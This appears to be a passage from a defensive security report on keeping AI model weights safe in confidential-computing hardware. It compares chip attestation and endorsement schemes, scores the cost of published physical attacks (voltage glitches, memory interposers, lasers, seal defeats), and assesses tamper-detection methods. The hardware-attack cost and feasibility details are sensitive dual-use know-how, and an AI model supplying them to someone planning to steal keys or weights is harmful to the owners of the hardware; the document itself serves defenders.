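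Checking whether a key has been revoked takes almost no effort and requires no trust beyond what the owner already places in the manufacturer. But revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. The researchers announced their theft, whereas a real thief would not, and could save the key for a single request. Intel invites reports of suspected misuse, but a forged quote may give an owner no reason to report anything.

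AMD's protection against stolen keys was weaker in 2021, when Buhren and Krachenfels found no way in SEV to limit an attestation key's lifetime. An owner who learns that an AMD chip is compromised can still block it in their own key service, because SEV-SNP reports include the chip's identifier.

### Lists of permitted chips

An owner can instead accept only chips on an approved list, rather than any genuine chip. This works even if nobody has discovered the theft, because a forged quote has to include the manufacturer's certificate for the stolen key, and that certificate identifies the chip the key came from. The attacker can change everything else in the quote, but can't change which chip the certificate identifies without the manufacturer's signing key.

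Google now publishes a list of this kind for TDX servers in its cloud. *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that a customer takes the processor's identifier from the certificate and looks it up in a public registry. The record gives the server's location and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also binds the quote to one virtual machine by including a hash of the machine's project number, zone and instance number. Otherwise, someone could answer with a quote from another virtual machine in the same cloud.

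Flashbots, which develops TEE-based services for Ethereum, has added the registry check to its verification software. It notes that the check takes a single web request, but would prefer a scheme that any hosting company could adopt.

The owner now has to trust Google to keep its servers physically secure and its registry accurate. Cloud customers already relied on Google's physical security, but they could not check that Google owned the machine. An insider who extracted a key from a server in the registry could still forge a quote that passed verification, including the part that identifies the virtual machine.

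### Organisational endorsement and TEE Anchor

The company that runs a server can approve a chip without a central list by signing a certificate that contains the chip's identifier. A verifier can then check the certificate alongside the ordinary attestation.

AMD offers cloud companies a version of this, called the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. As Sakurai explains, AMD keeps a secret for each registered company and derives attestation keys from it for that company's servers. The processor signs with one of these keys instead of the one derived from its fuses. An owner who accepts only reports signed with a chosen cloud company's keys would reject a forgery made with an ordinary chip's key. However, according to AMD's documentation, the scheme does not appear to be open to other organisations.

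Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to other owners. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that links one machine's identifier to a named owner. The statement is issued and signed not by Intel but by the owner, a cloud company or a manager of many machines, so the verifier has to decide which issuers to believe. The scheme is still young. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

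Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, applies the same idea to processors from different makers. It works in two stages:

1. An administrator checks the manufacturer's evidence for a server and extracts the chip's identifier. The organisation signs a certificate containing that identifier with its own certificate authority.
2. When the server requests a secret, the verifier performs ordinary attestation, checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers. It rejects the request if they differ.

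Sakurai based the certificate on the chip's identifier because attestation keys change with every security update, and the organisation would otherwise have to reissue its certificates each time. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

TEE Anchor assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. An AI company with its own data centre endorses its own servers, so no new outside party is involved. A company that rents servers has to rely on the cloud provider's certificates and physical security. In either case, the certificate identifies the organisation that claimed the machine but does not show how well that organisation guards the building.

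### Proof of Cloud

"Proof of Cloud" means cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. It is also the name of an alliance that maintains a registry of such machines. Rezabek and colleagues' protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), obtains the evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a machine starts and can sign them. Many cloud companies provide a virtual TPM for each virtual machine.

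DCEA compares the TPM's records with the measurements in the TDX quote. The virtual machine also includes a hash of the TPM's signing key in its quote, so a TPM report from another machine won't match. The cloud company certifies the TPM, which gives the verifier a second signature that doesn't depend on Intel. Unlike an ownership certificate, DCEA can also check which hypervisor is running on a server rented without the cloud company's own software.

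The owner has to trust the cloud company to protect its servers and issue certificates honestly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a company that attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for the company, but a single employee with access to a server may decide that the gain is worth the risk, especially if the server holds a frontier model.

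A stolen Intel key also weakens the protocol, because the attacker can forge a quote containing any TPM key's hash and any measurements. The defence then depends on the TPM evidence. Sakurai points out that TPMs have also had flaws, including TPM-Fail, which attackers could exploit without physical access.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a signed registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network and Phala Network among the alliance's members. The memory-bus researchers attacked systems belonging to both. According to Sakurai, registration can require members to witness the machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must vote to admit the machine. This spreads trust among several organisations but takes far more work than signing a certificate.

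| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | Intel TDX in Google's cloud | One web request per check |
| AMD's loaded key | AMD and a registered cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP | The company must register with AMD |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner or another issuer | Intel SGX and TDX | A signed statement for each machine, with renewals |
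| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel and AMD, with Arm CCA tested in emulation | About 5 ms per check on Intel, plus a certificate authority |
| DCEA | The cloud company | Intel TDX in the prototype | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM report, 550 ms for a physical one |

These delays matter little for key release, which happens when a server starts, because loading a terabyte of weights takes far longer.

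### Chips compromised before or after approval

A company may approve a chip whose key has already been stolen. Elod, a user of Intel's forum, pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* that an attacker could extract a key months or years before a company installs the processor. Second-hand processors are an obvious risk. Every report the attacker forged with the stolen key would then carry an approved identifier.

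Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's attestation data when the organisation deploys the machine, with a facility such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. Intel's ownership endorsements use an identifier that changes after such a reset, so a key stolen beforehand should no longer match a new endorsement. A reset cannot change AMD's ordinary attestation keys, because they derive from permanent fuses, so an owner who uses those keys depends on buying new processors through a supply chain they trust.

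*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes how a dishonest data-centre operator could also move an endorsed server somewhere unguarded. The server would keep its identifier and continue to pass verification until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records.

The format in Intel's scheme includes no way to revoke an endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the issuer sets a different period. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. An organisation that renewed its endorsements weekly would limit the exposure to about a week, provided that someone confirmed each server was still in its rack before each renewal.

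## What the attacks cost

Several attacks on server TEEs need less than $1,000 of equipment. That figure excludes the cost of finding the weakness, including skilled labor and ruined chips, and the cost of getting physical access to the target. Researchers usually report equipment costs but seldom report the others.

### The first success and later ones

The first successful attack usually costs much more than any later one. If developing an attack costs *R* and carrying it out costs *c* per chip, then attacking *n* chips costs *R* + *nc*.

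IOActive estimated that its ion-beam attack would take one to two weeks to develop and one to two days per target. At Keysight's figure of $400 to $600 an hour for a machine and operator, and eight hours of use each working day, development (*R*) would cost $16,000 to $48,000 and each target (*c*) would cost $3,200 to $9,600. A buyer would also have to spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on running the machine, so renting makes sense for anyone with only a few targets.

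For the voltage glitch on AMD's Secure Processor, *R* was mostly labour, including about 18 days of glitching on the Zen 3 processor. Buhren and Krachenfels then published their glitching firmware, payloads and key-derivation code under an open-source licence, so the next attacker avoids most of *R*.

Voltage attacks can become even cheaper. Keysight notes that they are suitable for modchips, small add-on circuits that inject faults automatically and typically cost under $100. Using a finished modchip takes far less skill than designing one.

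At the rate of Ledger Donjon's wallet challenge, an attacker would ruin two chips for every success. This hardly matters with microcontrollers, which are cheap, but a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the ruined chips could cost more than the laser.

The cost of access varies the most. Anyone can buy a processor that contains a genuine attestation key. Reaching a particular company's running server may require a burglary, a bribe or a job at the data centre, and none of the experiments included an estimate of that cost. The attacker also needs time at the target. On the Zen 3 processor, success took an average of 46.5 minutes at 3.14 seconds per attempt. That is nearly 900 restarts, which is trivial on a workbench but very awkward in a working data centre.

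### Scoring an attack in points

Smartcard evaluators have a standard method for combining these costs into a score. They work under Common Criteria, an international framework in which accredited laboratories test products against stated security claims. The method comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version for the EU's own certification scheme, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Outside smartcards, OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, part of an open specification for a root of trust, bases its attacker profile on the same method.

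Evaluators score an attack in two phases. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, on the assumption that a different attacker does this with a full set of instructions. The evaluators score each phase on the following factors and add everything together:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
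|---|---|---|
| Time, from under an hour to over four months | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise, from none to experts in several fields | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design, from public to closely guarded | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Samples, from under 10 to over 100 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment, from none to several bespoke instruments | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
| Special test samples, from public to closely guarded | 0 to 9 | Not allowed |

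The total determines which attackers the product can resist:

| Total points | Product resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No rating |
| 16 to 20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

One cheap successful attack is therefore enough to lower a product's rating, however well it resists others.

Equipment counts as "standard" up to a purchase price of €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000 and "bespoke" above that. ENISA states that these are market prices for instruments, not the cost of an attack. It lets evaluators reconsider a "bespoke" rating when an attacker could rent the instrument, as with an ion beam.

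Secrecy about the design can contribute a large share of the points. Thiebeauld (2015) rated a statistical attack that extracts an AES key from a secure element. His scores total 26 points, which is moderate on the current scale. Six of those points are for design information that only a few teams at the manufacturer would have. If that information leaked, the total would fall to 20, which is basic.

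Special test samples have some of their defences switched off or contain secrets that the evaluator already knows. Tropic Square provided such samples for Ledger Donjon's laser attack on the TROPIC01. Evaluators who use them add points for how hard it would be for a thief to get one. They also estimate the score for an attacker without such samples, and normally use the lower total.

An attack can also be rated "not practical", which gives the product a high rating whatever the other scores. How long an attack must take to count as not practical depends on what the key protects. ENISA gives the example of a card with its own key, which the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract the key is useless. If the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still succeed. The key that encrypts stored model weights is closer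 to the system-wide key, because it can decrypt any stolen copy of the file for as long as the model is valuable.

### A rating for the glitch on AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's processors are not smartcards, and the scores below are an illustration rather than an official evaluation. The published attack gives enough detail to judge each factor:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Judgement |
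|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | Over a month to develop, under a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert devised it; a proficient person could follow the published procedure |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | It required no confidential documents |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 10 processors |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | Standard |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 18 points |

A score of 18 corresponds to basic resistance. Two of the judgements are debatable. If the research took between a week and a month, the total falls to 16. If it required separate experts in fault injection and reverse engineering, the total rises to 20. Both totals still correspond to basic resistance, far below the 31 points that the most demanding smartcard evaluations require.

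The smartcard method scores access only by the number of samples the attacker needs. It assumes that the attacker can obtain samples and keep each one for as long as they like, so guards and locked doors add no points. If the glitch destroyed so many processors that each phase needed more than 100, the attack would gain 3 points for identification and 6 for exploitation. The total would rise to 27, which is moderate.

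Rarity can matter more. If a manufacturer makes *n* copies of a product, identification stops being practical when it requires at least

*n* / (1 + (log *n*)²)

samples, or 2,000 if that is lower. For exploitation, the power is 3 instead of 2 and the cap is 500. With a million processors in circulation, both caps apply. With a special run of 1,000, the limits are only 100 and 35, so an attack that used up 35 chips for each success would no longer count as practical.

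The 18 points apply to an attacker who has bought the processor. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, a separate method for larger security hardware, includes the attacker's window of opportunity as a factor, so it better fits a server in a guarded building, where someone may have an hour with the machine instead of a month.

For an attestation key, even 18 points may be too many. ENISA tells evaluators to award no exploitation points when the identification phase reveals a master key shared by every copy of the product. Each AMD processor has its own attestation key, but if an owner accepts any genuine processor, one stolen key is almost as useful to an attacker as a shared one. Unless the owner accepts only approved chips, the same reasoning would leave only the 11 identification points, which are too few for any rating.

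### What FIPS 140-3 levels promise

Hardware that stores keys often carries a different certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, which include the hardened appliances behind many key-management services. It has four levels, and the physical requirements grow with each:

- **Level 1** requires ordinary production-quality components.
- **Level 2** adds evidence of tampering, such as seals that break when someone opens the case.
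- **Level 3** requires a strong enclosure and a tamper response that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4** extends detection to the whole enclosure and requires protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures and against fault injection.

A FIPS level shows which protections a module has and that it passed the prescribed tests. It does not measure the time, skill or money needed to defeat them, so two Level 3 modules could receive quite different scores under the smartcard method. The two kinds of certificate cannot be converted into each other. An attack-potential rating is a more direct guide to how long a stolen appliance would protect a storage key.

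A FIPS certificate also covers only a defined module. A Level 3 appliance's enclosure does not protect the storage key if the appliance releases it to a server whose attestation key someone has stolen.

### Published attacks compared

The prices in the table cover equipment but not labour, samples or the target machine. Keysight estimated the prices of Cullen's and Courdesses's equipment, and dashes mark unknown figures.

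| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Preparation | Time per success | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | Memory module and control of the host | — | — | Altered virtual machine passes attestation |
| VoltPillager | About $30 | Inside of a running machine | — | About 2 minutes for the key calculation | AES key from an SGX enclave |
| Glitch on AMD's Secure Processor (Zen 3) | $42 | Motherboard of a machine the attacker can restart | Under 4 hours | 46.5 minutes on average | Attestation secrets and memory of virtual machines |
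| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Memory slot and control of the host | — | — | SGX memory, or forged attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Memory slot and control of the operating system | — | — | Key that certifies SGX and TDX attestations |
| Cullen's glitch on the RP2350 | Well under $1,000 | The chip's power pins | — | — | 128-bit secret |
| Courdesses's laser on the RP2350 | Under €1,000 | Exposed silicon | — | — | Ability to run unsigned firmware |
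| Hériveaux's laser on the ATECC508A | — | Exposed silicon | Under a month | Under 2 minutes | Secret from a data slot |
| Plin's laser on the RP2350 | About $250,000 | Exposed silicon | 55 hours of imaging | As little as 5 seconds to reopen debugging | 128-bit secret |
| Hermes | — | PCIe slot of a GPU without link encryption | — | 17 minutes at most | The whole model |
| Ion beam on the RP2350 | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy | The chip, which the attack destroys | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 days | Fuse contents, with paired bits combined |

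The price of an attack's equipment is a poor guide to the value of the secrets it extracts. A $42 setup extracted the secrets that a server processor's attestations rely on, while extracting one secret from a cheap microcontroller took $250,000 of equipment. The costs differ mainly because the manufacturers defended their chips differently.

The price column also omits the cost of gaining control of the host's software, which BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all require. A burglar could easily spend more on that than on the interposer.

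### Falling estimates

According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work estimated that a memory-bus interposition setup cost around $170,000. They called such figures vast overestimates and built their own setup for under $1,000.

Much of this fall in cost came from finding ways to use less capable equipment. The team bought outdated logic analysers not designed for the task, and used its control of the operating system to make up for the analysers' limits. The old estimate was therefore reasonable for a well-equipped laboratory, but too high as the minimum an attacker had to spend.

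Chuang and colleagues report that operators of blockchain systems often dismissed physical attacks as needing expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories, and they cite Secret Network's own technical paper as an example. They used a cheap setup to obtain Secret Network's master key.

Cheaper laser equipment is also becoming available. ENISA classes a high-end laser workstation as specialised, which implies a price of at least €10,000. Keysight describes Courdesses's home-built system, at under €1,000, as one of several low-cost laser setups now appearing. That system was good enough to attack the original RP2350, but Plin's attack on a later revision needed very precise aim, which a cheap laser might not have provided.

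In the smartcard method, reclassifying equipment from specialised to standard removes 2 points from each phase. A product that scored 33 would then score 29, and its resistance rating would fall from high to moderate with no change to the chip. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables regularly for this reason.

Published research can lower a rating more than falling equipment prices do. When someone invents a new type of attack, the certification body eventually sets a date after which evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into inventing it. If an evaluator treated the AMD glitch as a known technique that a proficient person could adapt to a new processor within a day, the identification score would drop from 11 to 4.

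A certificate reflects the knowledge and equipment available when the laboratory tested the hardware. Owners who rely on certified hardware to protect weights for several years should check whether the certifier has reassessed it against newer attacks.

A company can no longer exclude memory-bus attacks from its threat model on the grounds that the equipment is too expensive, because a $1,000 interposer is enough to carry one out. Cheaper equipment doesn't matter if the company excludes them because its servers are in a guarded building. In that case it should examine the guards, the technicians and the supply chain. Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever operates the server, so their position never depended on the price of the equipment.

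### Attackers from amateurs to states

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" by their people, time, money and existing infrastructure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report on protecting AI research, reuses these definitions. The last column below is a rough inference from the costs above.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget for the operation | Physical attacks probably within reach |
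|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 | BadRAM or a ready-made modchip, on a machine they already have |
| OC2, capable individuals | One professional for several weeks | $10,000 | Repeating the AMD glitch on a purchased processor |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | $1 million | Adapting TEE.fail, developing new glitches or laser attacks, renting an ion beam |
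| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people for a year | $10 million | Owning the laboratory, and combining attacks with agents or break-ins |
| OC5, the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | Possibly probing a working accelerator, and methods nobody has published |

TEE.fail would belong in the first row based on equipment price alone, but the attacker also needs a suitable server. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists can build the interposer, but reproducing the whole attack would probably take considerably more skill.

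OC3 is an awkward category for hardware because it includes both criminal groups and insiders. A criminal group has money and expertise but starts without access to the company, while an insider such as a technician can already open the servers but may have little money or expertise. Cheap equipment and published instructions help the technician most because they remove the need for much of either.

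The prices in the comparison matter much less to states. RAND points out that such attackers develop capabilities once and use them many times, so one more operation costs far less than building the capability. In the formula above, they have already paid *R*. A $300,000 ion-beam machine would be 3% of an OC4 budget and 0.03% of an OC5 budget, and an intelligence service may already own one.

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing to certify a new chip under the most demanding smartcard evaluation. Ten professionals working for three months would put in 30 person-months, and an OC4 operation with a hundred people working on one chip for a year could put in 1,200. The laboratory can do more in each person-month because it can use confidential designs and special samples that an attacker would have to steal. Even so, a high rating is much stronger evidence that a chip can resist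 a capable individual than that it can resist an OC4 operation.

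## What the attacks leave for defenders to detect

An attack that takes hundreds of attempts, or that requires someone to open a server, leaves traces. An owner who notices them in time can withhold the storage key. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, separate four kinds of protection that people often confuse:

| Term | What it does | Example | When the defender finds out |
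|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Makes physical access slow or expensive | Epoxy over a circuit board | Not at all, on its own |
| Tamper evidence | Leaves a lasting mark | A seal across a lid | At the next inspection |
| Tamper detection | Senses tampering while it happens | A switch under a lid | Immediately, if the sensor can send an alert |
| Tamper response | Acts automatically on what a sensor detects | Erasing keys | After the device has protected itself |

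If an attacker fits an interposer to a server's memory, a broken seal may reveal it a week later, after the attacker has obtained the storage key. A sensor can prevent the theft by making the key service refuse the server's next request.

### Signals from each kind of attack

Most of the researchers were trying to make an attack work and recorded signals only when these helped. The table separates what they reported from what seems likely to follow from their reports.

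| Attack | Possible signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch on AMD's Secure Processor | Many failed starts and a long delay before the server is ready | Reported by Buhren and Krachenfels |
| Voltage glitch on a running Intel processor | Crashes and freezes | Reported by the VoltPillager team |
| Laser fault | An alarm from a light or voltage sensor | Light-sensor alarms reported on one secure element |
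| Reopened debug port | A changed value in the debug register | Reported by Plin |
| Malicious expansion card | Refused memory requests, an unfamiliar device, or a link that renegotiates its speed | Refusals are standard IOMMU behaviour; the rest is inference |
| Memory interposer | An opened case, a shutdown, or changed memory timings | Inference |
| Stolen attestation key | A valid report from a chip the owner doesn't recognise | Inference from how certificates identify chips |

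The glitch on AMD's processor leaves other traces besides failed starts. A separate controller on the motherboard could detect failed attempts by watching the flash chip, as the attackers did, because the Secure Processor stops reading from the chip after a failed attempt. The controller could also compare the chip's contents with a known good copy, which would reveal the substitute public key.

Evidence of a reopened debug port can disappear when the processor resets. In Plin's experiment, debug access lasted until the next full reset, which restored the register to its normal value. A defender who suspects this kind of attack should therefore record the debug state before restarting the device. The defender can't rely on the chip's own software to do this, because it was not running when Plin read the secret. A second device would have to detect that the chip had stopped responding.

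Expansion cards and memory modules go through training, in which the two ends of a connection settle on a speed and signal timing. A new or replacement card has to train its link. An interposer lengthens the path to a memory module, so the firmware may settle on different timings. But temperature and ordinary repairs also change these values, so a change is a reason to inspect the server but doesn't prove an attack.

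### An alarm based on restarts

The glitch on AMD's processor succeeds in 0.129% of attempts on Zen 3, so it takes about 775 attempts on average. Nearly all of these are failed starts, about three seconds apart.

Buhren and Krachenfels do not give a normal restart rate. If we assume that a server normally restarts once every 30 days, an attack running for that long would restart it about 825,000 times, so even a crude counter should distinguish the attack from normal operation.

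Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers and raises an alarm when any of them restarts at least *k* times within one clock hour. Each server normally restarts once every 720 hours on average. If restarts are independent, the chance that a given server restarts at least *k* times in a given hour is roughly (1/720)ᵏ / *k*!, and the fleet runs for 87.6 million server-hours a year.

| Starts in an hour that trigger the alarm | Time from first attempt to alarm | Chance that the glitch has already worked | False alarms a year |
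|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 seconds | 0.3% | About 84 |
| 3 | 9 seconds | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 63 seconds | 2.5% | Practically none |

A threshold of 20 starts an hour works better than three because real restarts are not independent. A firmware update may need several in a row, and a faulty server can restart repeatedly. If a complete start takes at least five minutes, a server can complete only 12 an hour, so one that reaches 20 must be failing before its operating system loads. If broken hardware causes this in one in 1,000 servers each year, an operator with 10,000 servers gets 10 false alarms a year, and each of those servers needs a technician anyway.

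The 2.5% is approximate because successes in the experiment were spread unevenly over time. An operator could add a second limit on total unexplained starts since the last scheduled maintenance, which would also catch a slower series of attempts.

The alarm is useful because this attack has to succeed before the confidential virtual machine starts. If a server restarts repeatedly without explanation, the key service can withhold the storage key until someone has inspected the server, usually before the attacker has gained anything.

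The server's management controller or power equipment has to count the restarts, because the operating system never loads during a failed attempt. Buhren and Krachenfels had insiders such as system administrators in mind. An administrator may be able to edit the controller's log, so the count should go straight to a system that other people run. A company that rents its servers usually cannot see restarts and would have to get the figures from the cloud provider.

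The alarm does not help against an attacker who buys a processor and glitches it on a workbench, because the 775 failed starts happen away from the weight owner's site. The owner can detect only the forged attestation that follows, and only by checking it against a list of approved chips or their locations.

### Glitch detectors on the chip

Buhren and Krachenfels recommended giving processors such as AMD's the glitch detectors already common in smart cards. They thought a design in an NVIDIA patent was promising, in which circuits on several independent power supplies monitor each other's voltage. A glitch on one supply should then trigger an alarm from an unaffected circuit. They cautioned that some glitches might still cause a fault without setting off a particular detector.

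A voltage detector's threshold is harder to set for an accelerator than for a smart card. A GPU's current changes sharply as it starts and stops large calculations, which shifts its supply voltage. A detector sensitive enough to catch every dangerous glitch might therefore reset the GPU during normal work. A designer could use a strict threshold during startup, when the load is light and the signature checks run, and a looser one afterwards.

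Detectors also cover only some kinds of fault. Plin set the RP2350's glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity and still reopened the debug port with a laser. Published work mostly describes attacks that got past a detector. It seldom reports what share of attacks a detector catches or how often the detector resets a chip that isn't under attack, so buyers have little basis for comparing products.

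### Meshes and enclosures that produce a key

Hardware security modules, the appliances that store keys for a key-management service, often surround their circuits with a mesh of long, thin conductors that wind back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. A circuit inside, which runs on a battery when the power is off, continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If a drill or needle cuts a conductor or joins two together, the measurement changes and the module erases its keys.

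Staat and colleagues compare two certified products. Amazon's key-management appliance, with Level 3 physical security under the older FIPS 140-2 standard, has a metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, a Level 4 expansion card, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. The card's detection is much finer, but such modules are hard to manufacture, and nobody can open a mesh and reseal it.

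The public evidence for meshes is favourable but limited. Staat and colleagues knew of no successful public attack on a current hardware security module, although other researchers had defeated the tamper detection in payment terminals. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that researchers have broken an older IBM module, and they counted only four products with the highest FIPS rating. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, and neither publication gives detection or false-alarm rates for a mesh.

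Some enclosures generate the key themselves with a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy. One such cover contains a mesh whose capacitances vary slightly from unit to unit. The module measures them at each start to calculate its key, so it does not have to store the key while switched off. The cover protects the key without a battery, because drilling through it changes the capacitances and the module can no longer calculate the right key.

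Petrie and Aarne point out two weaknesses. Generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so the cover may need them as well. Also, once the module has generated the key, an attacker who reached the module's circuits without damaging the cover could read the key there.

### Radio sensing inside a server

A mesh suits a small module better than a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead used radio waves to monitor the inside of a metal server case. One antenna transmits and another receives. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so the received signal depends on the position of every cable, board and wall. The system records a reference measurement while the server is in a known good state and compares later measurements with it.

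For each frequency, let *a* be the strength of the reference signal and *b* the strength now. The difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

*d* is 0 if the two signals are equal, 0.2 if one is twice the other, and 1 if one disappears. The system averages *d* over hundreds of frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The team tested this on a running Dell server for ten days. A robot repeatedly lowered a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres into the case through holes in the lid. Meanwhile, the server alternated between idling and full load about every three hours, which changed its temperature and fan speeds. Before the test, the system took 300 measurements under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

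| Equipment | Positions detected, with no false alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network analyser | 114 to 116 of 117 | 97% to 99% |
| Radio chips costing under $5 each | 90 to 108 of 117 | 77% to 92% |

These results are encouraging but incomplete, because the team tested only 117 of the 170 positions where the needle could enter the case. Almost all of the tested positions were in the region that the antennas covered well. If the system had missed the needle at every untested position, even in its best result it would have detected the needle at only 68% of the 170. The researchers say that covering the rest would require more antennas.

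The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the threshold after the test so that no normal measurement would exceed it. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one every three days. A data centre needs a far lower rate, since even one false alarm per server each year would add up to about 27 a day across 10,000 servers.

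The test needle stood in for a thin probe. Opening the lid changed the signal much more, so this method should be good at detecting someone fitting a memory interposer while the sensor is running. But fitting one usually requires switching the server off, so the sensor needs its own battery. Staat and colleagues say the system must treat even a temporary loss of its own power as tampering.

In a follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the wide band of frequencies, which might interfere with other radio services. They tested 250 positions in a desktop computer with a needle 0.3 millimetres thick. The system detected the needle at every position when it used 7 GHz of bandwidth, but missed it at 77.2% of them with only 20 MHz. They again set the threshold to give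 no false alarms on their own measurements.

A panel of 64 small reflectors, switched by software, can change how waves travel through the case. This helps a narrowband sensor considerably, but in tests of 50 random settings at one frequency, the system still missed 36% to 70% of insertions, depending on the setting. The panel also makes the expected signal unpredictable to an outsider, so feeding the sensor a false signal should be harder.

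### Seals and the people who inspect them

Seals are much cheaper than sensors and need no power. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent 15 years testing them. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, a study of seals for computer equipment, reports that they learned how to defeat all 94 seals they examined. Johnston's later *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 seals it studied, including some used in nuclear applications.

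An attack counted as a defeat only if it opened the seal and then restored or replaced it without an inspector noticing. The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person a median of 43 seconds, with tools that cost a median of $5. More expensive seals were barely better, since each extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

The tests are less rigorous than these figures suggest. The team proved only 7% of its 393 attacks in blind tests with real users or inspectors. It judged the success of another 34% itself because it had nobody to test them on. The results are also 20 years old. Even so, an intact seal is not proof that nobody has opened a server.

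Better inspection would help. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, most of which involved changing how people install and check the seals. Inspectors need training, practice and samples of attacked seals.

Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide it. The anti-evidence seal instead stores information when installed and erases that information if it detects tampering. The inspector checks that the information is still there, and an intruder cannot restore it without knowing what it was. Enclosures that derive a key from their own structure work on a similar principle.

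### Protecting an accelerator rack

Heat is the most obvious obstacle to using these methods on AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that one B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that any enclosure must release heat without weakening its security boundary, and that adapting existing designs may take substantial work.

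Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the boundary. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can also contain the cooler, but air or liquid then has to cross the wall. For air cooling, they suggest using metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio sensing. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

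Maintenance may be a bigger problem than heat. A sealed enclosure works best if nobody ever opens it, but accelerators fail. If each one has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) in an enclosure of eight and 98% (1 − 0.95⁷²) in a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. Smaller enclosures would need opening less often, but each must fit a particular product more closely.

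Radio sensing is easier to combine with repairs, because a technician can close the case and record a new reference. But anything in the case at that point becomes part of the reference, including an interposer the technician has just fitted, so someone else should inspect the work before the system accepts the new reference. The method also needs testing on trays of accelerators. The Dell server's processor temperature varied by a little over 20°C, but a tray of accelerators uses far more power, has different cooling and contains many more cables.

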